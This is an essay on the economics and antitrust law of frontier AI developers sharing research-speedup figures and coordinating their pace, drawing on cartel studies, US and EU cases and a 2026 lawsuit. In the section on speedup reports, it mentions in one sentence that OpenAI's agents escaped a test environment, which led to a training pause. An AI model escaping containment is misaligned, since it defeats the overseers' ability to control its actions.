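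How much an average of speedup figures conceals depends on why the figures vary. Averaging smooths out measurement errors and lucky quarters that affect only one developer, but not the effect of a new coding tool that helps all of them. An average also conceals less when there are very few contributors, because each one's figure makes up more of it.

Real cartels have relied on pooled data. Awaya and Krishna recount that members of a European copper tube cartel first exchanged sales figures directly, then switched to a statistical bureau that sent back only totals. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) describes how makers of a type of graphite passed around a calculator into which each secretly entered its own sales, so that everyone saw only the total. These firms were already breaking the law, so they probably weren't hiding their individual figures to comply with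 it. *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, by Genesove and Mullin, describes an earlier American example, in which a trade association added up sugar refiners' production and delivery figures. Refiners could compare their own figures with the totals to monitor their market share.

Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that detailed information helps cartel members cheat as well as catch cheats. Suppose each firm has agreed to stay out of the others' home markets. A firm would notice a rival entering its own market, so it gains little from reports about sales elsewhere. But it could use those reports to see which foreign market was booming and therefore most profitable to invade. Under such conditions, a cartel can be easier to sustain when its members know less about one another.

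A detailed report on AI research could have a similar effect. If it shows that a developer's closest rival is struggling to automate an important task, the developer might decide to break the pacing agreement then. This is a weak defense of detailed exchanges, because the result depends on firms dividing up markets and easily detecting when a rival enters theirs, and secret research is much harder to detect. Developers in a pacing agreement would probably care more about using the reports to monitor each other than about this risk.

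### What an exchange can improve

The OECD note also describes benefits of sharing information. Firms that know more about costs and demand can match their output to conditions, and they may go ahead with a large, irreversible investment if shared data reduces their uncertainty about the future. Customers do not always gain, because they sometimes do best when firms misjudge the market and produce too much. According to the note, benefits are more likely when the information also reaches people outside the group of competitors.

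Sharing research results has another benefit, because many firms can use the same discovery. If five developers each test the same failed training method, four of the tests are wasted. But a firm may do less research if its rivals will get the results for free.

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two firms that first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. Research that lowers one firm's unit cost by one dollar also lowers its rival's by *β* dollars, where *β* is between 0 and 1. The rival gains from its own lower cost but loses because it faces a stronger competitor. Because demand in the model is linear, the rival's output depends twice as strongly on its own cost as on the other firm's, so the net effect on its output is proportional to 2*β* − 1.

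The rival therefore gains if *β* is above one half and loses if it is below. Firms that choose their research budgets separately ignore this effect, while firms that choose them jointly take it into account. Joint decisions lead to more research when spillovers are large and less when they are small. Frontier developers guard their best methods, which suggests small spillovers, although staff who change jobs take some knowledge with them. If spillovers are small, developers that set research budgets together to maximize profit would tend to cut their budgets. The model leaves out any danger from the research, so it cannot show whether a slowdown for safety would be worthwhile.

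Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, found that when firms share research results, technology can improve less and prices can end up higher than if they had done their research independently. This can happen even if the firms set their research budgets separately, because each relies on the others' work. In most versions of the model, customers and firms together do best when the firms share all results and choose their research budgets jointly, while still competing to sell their products.

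These models concern methods, whereas a speedup figure only measures how well a method works. The figure may save a rival from a wasteful trial, but it is usually much less useful for research than the method itself.

Regular figures are more useful than a single technique for monitoring a rival, because they track its overall pace and a technique reveals little about it. A private exchange of figures may thus benefit research less than an exchange of methods would, and give more help to developers that want to coordinate. The best argument for sharing figures is that the public and safety researchers could learn from them, but this requires publishing them.

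### Evidence from concrete, gasoline and company reports

Publishing information also carries risks, as Denmark's competition authority discovered. In October 1993 it decided to collect invoice prices for ready-mixed concrete and publish them by firm, hoping that builders would use them to bargain. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) examined prices at 18 production sites in three regions. For each site the authority published the list price, the average price paid, and the average of the five lowest prices, typically three months late. Average prices of the two grades of concrete covered rose by 15–20% within a year, while general inflation was 1–2%. Around the city of Aarhus, prices at different firms also moved closer together.

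Albaek and colleagues looked for other explanations. Construction was recovering from a recession, but concrete production was still below its 1991 level, and plants had used only about 41% of their capacity in 1987, when production was far higher. Wages and energy prices were nearly flat, and the price of cement fell. The researchers concluded that publication had probably let firms see and match one another's secret discounts, which had averaged more than a quarter of the list price.

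This evidence is suggestive, but the study had only seven observations per site and no clean comparison group. Prices also rose much more around Aarhus than in the other two regions. That fits the coordination explanation, since the published prices covered nearly all the local competitors there, but it means that much of the national result comes from one region. The authority stopped publishing the prices in 1996.

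Luco (2018), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, could better isolate the effect of disclosure because Chile introduced it in stages. In 2012 the country required gas stations to post their prices on a government website and update them within 15 minutes of any change. The website covered Santiago first and the rest of the country over the next few months, so Luco could compare places that already had disclosure with places that did not. Across six cities between 2010 and 2013, disclosure raised margins by 9% on average. Margins rose least, and sometimes fell, where more drivers used a smartphone app to look for cheap gasoline, so disclosure mainly helped the stations when few customers used the information.

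Other disclosure rules have lowered prices. In one study Luco cites, signs listing nearby stations' prices on Italian highways cut margins by 20%. In another, Israeli supermarket prices fell several months after they went online. Disclosure can also take years to harm competition. Gas stations in Perth, Australia, had to announce the next day's prices, and they took 12 years to learn to use the announcements to coordinate.

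Cutting off one firm's access may not restore competition either. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) studied Australian gasoline retailers after an antitrust settlement removed one company from a service that shared detailed, frequent price data. Competition weakened because the company could no longer react to every price cut, which made its own higher prices more credible to its rivals. An exchange that leaves out one main AI developer would not necessarily be safer for competition than one that includes them all.

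Company reports can also help rivals coordinate. Bourveau, She and Žaldokas (2020), in *Corporate Disclosure as a Tacit Coordination Mechanism*, studied what US firms did after governments strengthened enforcement against cartels. The firms began to disclose more about their customers, contracts and products, and these changes were associated with higher profits later. Bourveau, She and Žaldokas interpret this as some firms replacing secret contact with public signals. Higher profits do not prove this, since firms may have had other reasons to disclose more, but the study is a reason not to assume that information is harmless because it appears in an annual report.

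All this evidence concerns prices, sales or general business information. Sharing speedup figures could lead to weaker coordination, because a developer can change a price in minutes but may need months to change its research program. Customers are also less able to use the figures against the developers. There seems to be no comparable study of rivals that exchanged measures of their research pace.

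The closest evidence comes from research disclosures that did not measure pace. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) found that drug companies were more than twice as likely to end a project after a competitor's failure in the same market and technology area. Some of those decisions probably avoided wasted work, though a rival's failure can also scare a company away from a project that would have succeeded. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) studied a 1999 US law that made most patent applications public sooner. Compared with matching European patents, the US ones received more and faster citations, and very similar patents overlapped less, which suggests less duplicated research. News about rivals' research changes what companies do, and these two studies point more toward learning than collusion. But both concern disclosures about particular projects,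 which are closer to sharing a method than a speedup figure.

### Does knowing a rival's progress make developers more cautious?

Even without an agreement among developers, shared figures could change how fast they race. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models two firms competing to finish a research project first. In the model, the firms try hardest when they are close together, and the leader tries harder than the follower. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, 1983) shows that a firm may give up when it knows it is behind and sees no way to overtake, and the leader can then relax. If the follower can still leap ahead, both keep racing.

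These models suggest that the effect of a speedup figure depends on the gap it reveals. A developer that learns it is far ahead may feel able to spend longer on safety tests. A developer that thought it was comfortably ahead but learns that a rival is level with it may cut those tests short.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, applies this idea to AI. In its model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each chooses how much care to take. Taking less care makes a team more likely to finish first but also makes a disaster more likely if it wins. The danger rises as the teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can skimp on safety to catch up, and the leader then has to skimp too. If nobody knows who is ahead, a team has less reason to think that slightly reducing safety will win the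 race.

This result weakens the argument that developers would slow down if they could see one another's progress. However, the model assumes that developers cannot make agreements, that one team wins, and that the public does nothing with the information. Governments might respond to higher figures by requiring more safety work, and developers might promise restraint if they could verify one another's. The model is a reason to worry about private exchanges in a close race, but it cannot show whether publication would make the race more dangerous.

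An industry average hides the size of the gap between any two companies, but it can still pressure a company to move faster. A developer that gets a 30% speedup from AI and sees an average of 45% knows that at least one rival is ahead of it, though not which one.

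## Can developers break the law by agreeing on research pace, with no price involved?

A pacing agreement between developers could be illegal even though it would not fix prices or divide up customers, because companies compete on quality as well as price. Article 101 of the EU treaty explicitly forbids agreements that limit "technical development". The Sherman Act does not list specific kinds of forbidden agreements, but the US government has applied it to research since at least the 1960s. The three most useful precedents all involve carmakers and the environment.

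### Smog controls, diesel exhaust and scrap cars

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. It alleged that they had conspired to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on them from other companies (*United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970).

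TIME reported at the time that General Motors had developed a device, costing buyers $5 to $10, that fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine. The industry fitted it to all cars from the 1963 models onward, but the government claimed that the companies could have done so a year earlier and had agreed to wait. It also claimed that executives had lied when they said it was technologically impossible to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models. The companies denied wrongdoing. Chrysler said the charges would discourage the joint work on pollution that the government had encouraged.

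The parties settled that October without a trial, so no court decided whether the companies had agreed to a delay, or whether such an agreement would be per se illegal. The carmakers admitted nothing and paid no fine. An earlier grand jury had sat for 18 months without indicting anyone.

The settlement still shows what the government considered dangerous. The original decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about their emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) relaxed these terms and permitted lawful joint research, but it still prohibited any agreement to delay installing a device or to restrict a company's choice of installation date.

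Private plaintiffs also sued the carmakers, in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*. They relied on a 1955 agreement to share patents and on loosely defined acts of delay, but conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay. Delay is hard to prove because nobody can observe when a device would have arrived if the companies had competed. A plaintiff who claimed that developers had slowed AI research would have the same problem.

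In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over diesel exhaust. Diesel cars can remove harmful nitrogen oxides by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. A bigger tank lets a car inject more AdBlue or go longer between refills, but takes up space. At technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges, and reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue a car would use on average. Each company therefore knew that the others would not compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do it. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel.

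This was the first time the Commission had treated collusion on technical development alone as a cartel, and it reduced the fines partly for that reason. It did not have to prove that the air had become dirtier or that buyers had paid more. It also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank, quality standards for the fluid and joint work on dosing software. Developers could similarly agree on how to measure research automation while leaving each company to decide how much of it to pursue.

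In April 2025 the Commission fined 15 carmakers and the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association about €458 million over the recycling of scrap cars. For more than 15 years the companies had agreed not to pay dismantlers for processing old vehicles, and not to advertise how much of a car could be recycled or how much recycled material a new car contained. The Commission concluded that the advertising agreement was meant to stop buyers from taking recycling into account, because their doing so would have put pressure on the companies to do more than the law required. The association had organized many of the meetings. Mercedes-Benz, which had revealed the cartel, paid nothing. The UK authority fined ten carmakers and two trade bodies nearly £78 million on the same day for similar conduct.

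The carmakers were accused of holding back improvements that would have benefited the public, whereas developers in a pacing agreement would say they were holding back improvements that might endanger it. This difference could affect how eager an enforcer is to bring a case. It has less effect on whether the agreement restricts competition, because the companies would still be deciding together how good their products should be.

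### When silence is the restraint

The recycling case suggests that contributors to a pooled report could create a problem by promising that nobody will publish an individual figure. They may want that promise because each published figure makes the remaining ones easier to work out from the average. But it would also prevent a developer from advertising that it automates its research more cautiously or more effectively than its rivals. Customers, job applicants and governments would lose a comparison that competition might have given them.

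US law has a similar precedent in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). A group of dentists agreed not to send X-rays to insurers, which used them to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists argued that insurers might make bad decisions from X-rays alone and deny patients needed care. The Supreme Court rejected this defense. It held the agreement unlawful because the dentists had withheld information their customers wanted, even without detailed proof that the agreement had raised prices.

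Agreeing to keep research secret is not always illegal. The 1982 smog judgment did not ban agreements to "restrict publicity of research and development", but required the carmakers to send the Justice Department a copy of any they made. Companies working on a joint invention may have good reason to keep it secret until they have patented it. The organizer of a data pool also has good reason to protect the data it receives.

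In the safer design, the organizer promises each contributor confidentiality, but any contributor may publish its own number at any time. If too many publish, the organizer can withhold the average, which protects the others' numbers without requiring any developer to stay silent.

### Why safety is a weak defense in US law

Developers could argue that a slower pace is worth the loss of competition because it prevents disasters. The main obstacle to this argument is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from discussing fees with a prospective client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society said that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defense without deciding whether bidding was dangerous. Under the rule of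 reason, a defendant can argue that a restraint improves competition, but not that competition itself is harmful. The Court added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

The argument for a pacing agreement closely resembles the engineers' argument. Its supporters say that companies racing to build better models will neglect safety, as the engineers said of firms competing on price. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. However, a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired an engineer. The scale of the possible harm may be a better distinction, but the 1978 opinion gives little reason to think it would be enough.

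Courts might find a pacing agreement illegal without considering the reasons for it. Felstead points out that an agreement to stop developing and releasing products looks like a limit on output, which courts usually treat as per se illegal. The Supreme Court made an exception in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). It applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because a sports league needs some common rules to exist, but it still struck the limits down. AI developers can build models without a common pace, so they would find it harder to claim the same exception.

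A narrow safety standard is easier to defend because it can improve competition. Customers who cannot test a model for dangerous behavior may be more willing to buy one that has passed a credible test, even from an unfamiliar company. Developers can then compete to pass the test sooner or at lower cost. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court recognized that private safety standards can have such benefits if experts set them on the merits, through a process that keeps companies with a financial stake from biasing the result. In that case, makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring had packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used code.

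Suppose developers adopt a rule that AI agents may not change training code without monitoring. Each developer can still automate as much research as it likes, and one with better monitoring may be able to automate more. By contrast, a rule that agents may do no more than half of all research would limit even a developer that had solved the safety problem. The monitoring rule could also slow research, but only as a side effect of requiring a precaution. Companies may therefore have more room for joint safety work than the arguments over a general slowdown suggest. Miller reaches the same conclusion in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

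### Buist v. Anthropic

A lawsuit filed on September 18, 2026, in federal court in Northern California could test these ideas. The defendants are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. The four plaintiffs, who live in Florida and California according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, each pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They want to represent all other paid subscribers in the country, and they seek triple damages, a court order stopping the alleged pact, and a jury trial.

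The complaint alleges that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. Subscribers would then get less for their money than if each company had improved its models as fast as competition required. The plaintiffs object to companies privately agreeing to slow down, but they accept that any company may slow down on its own for safety's sake and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

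*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint traces the coordination to a July statement signed by senior employees of several developers. They called for government support for a global effort to slow automated AI development, and described "intense competitive pressure" on companies not to slow down alone. The main events took place on September 12, when Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for industry-wide cooperation on pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed.

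Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

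The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, and alleges that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It cites no leaked emails, meeting minutes or confidential witnesses.

The request for a waiver is weak evidence, since a careful company asks about the law before it acts, and courts would discourage that caution if they treated the request as an admission. Praising an essay also falls well short of promising to follow it. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it confirms direct contact between rivals. In the turkey litigation, direct communications about production cuts helped keep three processors in the case. But the developers may have discussed only safety tests or security incidents, neither of which would require them to agree on a pace.

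Both sides of an antitrust case could cite Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A plaintiff could reply that a cartel offers its members the same thing, since each can hold back without losing ground to the others. However, Amodei also wrote that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, so the essay reads more like a proposal for a future arrangement than the terms of an existing one. The only immediate commitment Amodei made for Anthropic was to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

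Press reports up to early December mention no ruling on the claims and no formal defense. The companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment. They will probably deny that any agreement existed, and may argue that their statements were part of a public debate about what the government should do. They can also question the harm, because the plaintiffs sued six days after the alleged pact took shape, when few subscribers could have noticed slower improvement. That is a bigger problem for the damages claim than for the request for a court order, because US law allows such orders against threatened harm.

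### When do public statements amount to an agreement?

Rivals often do the same thing at the same time without agreeing to it. If one airline cuts a fare, others may follow to avoid losing passengers. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused the large regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The complaint quoted one chief executive as saying that entering another company's territory might make a quick profit, "but that doesn't make it right". The Supreme Court dismissed the case because a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible. Parallel behavior alone does not meet that standard, even if the companies are watching one another, and each phone company had its own reasons to stay in its territory.

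An older case is more helpful to the Buist plaintiffs. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas theater chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices and other restrictions on competing theaters. Each letter named all eight recipients. There was no direct proof that the distributors had discussed it with one another, but they largely did as the letter asked. The Supreme Court held that knowing of the plan for joint action and taking part in it was enough to establish a conspiracy. When a proposal appears in a public essay, each company likewise knows that its rivals have received it. But the distributors changed their terms, whereas the executives' replies to Amodei show agreement with an idea. The Buist plaintiffs would have a stronger case if all four companies then slowed down in ways that made little sense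 for any of them alone.

An invitation to collude can lead to an antitrust suit even if nobody accepts it. In 1982 the head of American Airlines phoned the head of its competitor Braniff and suggested they both raise fares by 20%. Braniff's chief executive recorded the call and refused. There was no agreement, so Section 1 did not apply, but an appeals court let the government sue for attempted monopolization.

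The Federal Trade Commission can also challenge invitations to collude under a separate law against unfair methods of competition. In 2004 the chief executive of Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, explained in detail on a public call with investors how the company would end a price war if its only major rival cooperated. The commission charged that the remarks were an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. Private parties cannot sue under that law, so the Buist plaintiffs could not use it.

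Competitors can also negotiate through public announcements. In 1992 the Justice Department sued eight airlines and the company that ran their shared fare database, alleging that the airlines had posted future fare increases, watched how rivals responded, and then revised or withdrawn the increases until everyone matched. Few passengers could buy tickets at these future fares, so the announcements were useful mainly to competitors. The airlines settled and agreed to stop announcing most fare changes in advance.

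Courts have found ordinary corporate statements harder to judge. Passengers sued Delta and AirTran in 2009 after executives discussed baggage fees on investor calls and both airlines introduced a fee within about a week of each other. The judge let the case proceed in 2010 but ruled for the airlines in 2017, after finding too little evidence of an agreement. In a separate case in 2016, a judge let passengers sue four large airlines whose executives had praised "capacity discipline", meaning limits on the number of seats. American and Southwest later settled for a total of $60 million without admitting wrongdoing. A developer could therefore spend years defending its public statements, even if it eventually won.

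A useful test is whether a statement would make sense if no rival heard it. OpenAI can publish its agents' success rates because investors, recruits and governments want to know them, but a statement such as "we will delay our next model by three months if Google does the same" is most useful to Google.

### When would speedup reports look like policing?

Regular reports of speedup figures are not, on their own, evidence of a pacing agreement. They become more suspicious if developers are also discussing how fast they should go, because an agreement on pace needs some way to detect cheating, and the reports could provide one.

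Felstead describes a pause proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model fails pauses work on it and notifies the others, which then pause work on similar models until someone finds adequate safeguards. This raises little legal concern if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, but a formal agreement to pause carries a high risk. In a third version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output.

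A speedup figure could take the place of the test in such a scheme. For example, an auditor might collect each developer's automation rate every quarter and tell all of them to pause for three months once any rate exceeded 60%. The figures would be part of the mechanism that limits output, so the developers could not easily defend them as public information, even if the auditor published them. Felstead notes that the features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove an agreement exists.

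Reports are easiest to defend if each developer decides independently to publish them, for reasons that hold whatever its rivals do. It also helps if the reports began before any talk of a coordinated slowdown and go to everyone at the same time. A developer that pauses training after its agents escape a test environment, as OpenAI did in September, has its own reason to slow down. If its figures fall afterward, the drop results from that decision and does not suggest an agreement with rivals.

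Suppose instead that five developers meet in January to discuss pacing, and in February each starts sending a quarterly figure to the others. They later add computing budgets and headcounts to the reports. In the summer one developer's figure jumps, and two of the others phone to ask why. That developer then postpones a training run. None of these steps would prove an agreement, but together they would give a plaintiff a convincing account of how the developers monitored one another. Delaying the reports by a few months might not help, because even fairly old data can sustain a pacing agreement (see the example of reporting lags in the previous section).

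Outsiders want some of the same additions, along with independent checks, but these would also help developers catch rivals that break an agreement on pace. Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key step for verifying any pacing commitments. Anthropic can truthfully say that it invited the evaluators on its own, but a plaintiff could quote that passage to argue that their reports were meant to support a broader agreement. The arrangement would be easier to defend if each developer set its evaluators' terms separately and the evaluators reported on safety practices without telling one developer whether another was going too fast.

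The same applies to a pool. Its members should not discuss what growth rate is acceptable, and the organizer should not publish a target alongside the average. An outsider, such as a university or a standards body, could choose the metrics and reporting dates. Developers who also want to discuss a slowdown should keep those talks separate from the pool, though a court could still consider the two together.

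Conditional promises to slow down are harder to judge. Felstead quotes Anthropic as saying it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. If OpenAI and Google made similar public statements, and all three then published quarterly figures and slowed down, there might be no private contact for a plaintiff to discover. A court could still treat the statements as an offer and acceptance, and the figures as a way to check performance. A developer could reduce this risk by promising to pause at a certain level of automation whatever its rivals do. That promise would require no agreement, but the developer might be the only one to stop.

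## How do European and UK rules differ?

A promise to slow down if rivals do the same, or a private exchange of research plans, is probably riskier in Europe than in the United States. EU competition law covers contacts between rivals that stop short of an agreement, and it can prohibit some exchanges of information without proof that they harmed anyone. Hua and Belfield (2021) point out in *AI & Antitrust* that the law applies to any foreign company with customers in the EU, including American developers, and that fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

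### Article 101 and concerted practices

Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between companies, decisions by their associations, and "concerted practices" if these may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. A concerted practice is looser than an agreement. According to the European Court of Justice's *T-Mobile v NMa* (2009), companies engage in one when they knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. A company may watch its rivals and adapt to what they do, but it may not contact them to influence their behavior or reveal its own plans if this would distort normal competition.

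An authority has to show that the companies were in contact, that they then acted on the market, and that the contact affected how they acted. EU law makes the last step easier by presuming that a company which takes part in such contacts and stays in the market uses what it learned, unless the company proves that it didn't.

In the T-Mobile case, the European Court of Justice held that one meeting between competitors can be enough to break EU competition law, especially if they want to coordinate a single change. In June 2001 the five companies that ran the Netherlands' mobile networks met and discussed cutting the commission they paid dealers for signing up contract customers. The Dutch competition authority fined them. It did not matter that dealers' commissions are not consumer prices. The Court left it to the Dutch courts to decide whether this meeting had removed uncertainty about what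 the companies would do.

The presumption also covers companies that only listen, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) explain. Suppose a researcher from one developer tells a safety workshop that the company will hand most of its experiments to AI agents in March. Rivals in the room should object at once, leave if the discussion continues, and have their objection recorded. If they stay silent, an authority can presume that they took the information into account in their own plans. In the United States, a plaintiff would first have to show that the companies had acted together.

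### From tractors to Portuguese banks

If an exchange is a restriction by object, an authority does not have to prove its effects. Otherwise, it must show that the exchange appreciably harmed competition or was likely to. The main EU cases help distinguish the two kinds of exchange.

The European Commission (1992) objected to an information exchange between companies that made or imported tractors for the UK market, including Ford, Massey-Ferguson and John Deere. Vehicle registration data let each member see the others' sales in detail. The Commission did not need to find a price-fixing agreement. In *John Deere* (1998), the Court of Justice accepted that, in a highly concentrated market, such an exchange weakens competition by letting companies learn one another's market positions and strategies. Potential effects on competition were enough to make the exchange unlawful. Sharing records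 of what companies have already done can therefore be unlawful, even if the records contain no prices.

*Asnef-Equifax* (2006) is more encouraging for a pool. It concerned a Spanish register that let lenders check whether a prospective borrower had repaid earlier loans. The Court held that such a register does not, by nature, restrict competition. Its effects depend on how concentrated the market is, what the data reveals about each lender, and whether all lenders can join on fair terms. Access matters because an exchange can also harm the companies it leaves out. If a few leading developers shared detailed figures only with each other, smaller rivals could complain that they were at a disadvantage. Publishing the results would largely remove that problem.

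In *Dole* (2015), banana importers phoned one another before setting their weekly quotation prices and discussed factors that would affect those prices. They argued that customers usually paid a different price from the one quoted. The Court still found a restriction by object, because the calls reduced uncertainty about what each importer would do. Speedup figures are less closely related to prices than the factors the importers discussed, but the case suggests that companies cannot make an exchange safe by discussing the reasons for a decision instead of the decision itself.

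The Court went further in *Banco BPN* (2024). For more than ten years, 14 Portuguese lenders had exchanged monthly information about their loans, including how much each had lent the previous month and planned changes to credit spreads (the margin a bank adds to its own cost of borrowing). Portugal's competition authority fined them €225 million without alleging that they had fixed prices or divided up the market. According to the Court's press release, *The exchange of information over a period of more than ten years* (2024), even a "standalone" exchange of this sort can be a restriction by object. Guyon and Klein (2024), in *The ECJ is Not Banking on Credit Institutions (Banco BPN Case)*, describe this as the Court's first such ruling. The Court left the final decision to the Portuguese competition court.

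An exchange falls into this category only if the information is confidential and strategic. Information is strategic if rivals could combine it with what they already know to work out how a company intends to compete. Past figures can meet this test. The European Court of Justice thought even the previous month's lending volumes might help reveal the banks' intentions.

An unpublished automation rate is confidential, but whether it is strategic is less clear. Rivals might combine it with a developer's computing purchases and the usual gap between its releases to estimate when its next model will arrive. That estimate would be much rougher than a bank's own statement that it plans to change its margins. Wingerter (2024), in *Autonomer Informationsaustausch als bezweckte Wettbewerbsbeschränkung*, summarizes the ruling as applying to detailed monthly exchanges in concentrated markets with barriers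 to entry. Frontier AI has high barriers to entry, but developers could dispute how concentrated the market is, as they could in the United States.

### The Commission's tests for safer data

The European Commission's guidelines do not bind the EU courts, but they show how the Commission is likely to judge an exchange. Unlike the Agri Stats settlement, they set no minimum number of contributors and no fixed delay.

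Averages and totals are less risky if it is hard to tell which company supplied which figure. The European Commission makes an exception for small groups of companies that hold a large share of the market, because an average can still reveal that one of them is cheating on a collusive agreement. In its example, three companies hold 80% of a stable, simple market that is hard to enter, and they exchange details of their costs to become more efficient. They could have a third party turn the data into an anonymous ranking, but the Commission warns that even this might help them collude. Frontier AI is also hard to enter, but it is neither stable nor simple, which makes an average safer.

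The age at which data counts as historical, and so carries less risk, depends on the industry. In past cases, the Commission has drawn the line at one year. One guide is whether the data is several times older than the industry's usual pricing cycle or contract. AI subscriptions often last a month, so by that measure figures could count as historical within a few months. Research decisions take longer. If a developer plans its computing purchases two years ahead, figures would have to be many years old to count as historical, and by then they would be of little use.

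Public data is usually safe to share if customers and competitors can all get it easily. A private exchange can still raise competition concerns if it is more detailed or more frequent than the public data, or includes comments on what rivals should do. For example, a developer that publishes an annual success rate could not assume it may also send rivals monthly rates for each type of task.

A developer that publishes figures on its own also takes some legal risk. The European Commission warns that companies in a market with few competitors and high barriers to entry may be restricting competition if they continuously publish information with no apparent benefit to consumers. It gives research and development costs as an example. A developer that regularly announces how much computing power its agents use would have to explain who benefits. Investor demand for the figure would not be enough,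 since investors also gain when companies collude. The developer would have a better answer if customers used the figures to judge how carefully it supervises its agents.

The Commission also advises companies not to announce strategic steps that depend on what their competitors do. A public promise to pause if others pause is such an announcement.

Companies that need to share sensitive data can limit who sees it. They can give it to a trustee, an independent third party that combines the figures, or to a "clean team" of employees who have no role in commercial operations and must keep the data confidential. Members of a data pool should see only their own figures and the combined result, and the pool should collect only the data it needs. For speedup figures, a trustee would probably work better than a clean team, because the employees who best understand the figures are often the researchers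 who decide what to automate next, whom a clean team would have to exclude. Using a trustee doesn't make an unlawful scheme lawful, and a trustee that knowingly helps companies collude can also be held liable.

### Research plans and technology

The European Commission distinguishes between general technical knowledge and a company's own plans. Companies can normally discuss non-confidential standards, safety issues and whether particular equipment is suitable, but they should not discuss when one of them intends to adopt that equipment. By analogy, AI developers could compare published evidence on whether agents can monitor training runs, but should not tell one another when they will replace their own staff with agents. A named developer's current automation rate falls somewhere in between, because it shows how far the company has already adopted the technology.

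Joint lobbying can also break competition law. In another of the Commission's examples, companies worried about stricter environmental rules meet to agree on a position. They may compare historical data on their existing products if it does not reveal their market strategies. If they start to discuss products in development or how they would react to one another, they risk reaching an understanding that none of them will do more than the law requires. That would be a restriction by object, as in the car emissions case. AI companies that meet to discuss a proposed law on automated research would face a similar risk.

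### Could a pool qualify for an exemption?

An arrangement that restricts competition can still be lawful under Article 101(3) if the companies prove that it meets four conditions. It must produce efficiency gains, such as better products or technical progress, and the restriction must be indispensable to those gains. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefits, and the companies must not be able to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

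Developers could reasonably defend a pool that publishes only averages. The Commission accepts that companies can become more efficient by comparing themselves with the best in their industry, and developers that see an average would still compete to build better models. Swapping named figures would be harder to defend as indispensable, because averages or anonymous rankings usually serve the same purpose with less risk.

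The condition that consumers benefit may be the hardest to meet. The European Commission defines "consumers" as the companies' direct and indirect customers. An early warning of dangerously fast progress would benefit everyone, including people who never use AI. Many members of the public are customers, but developers would still have to show that customers gained enough to make up for any loss of competition.

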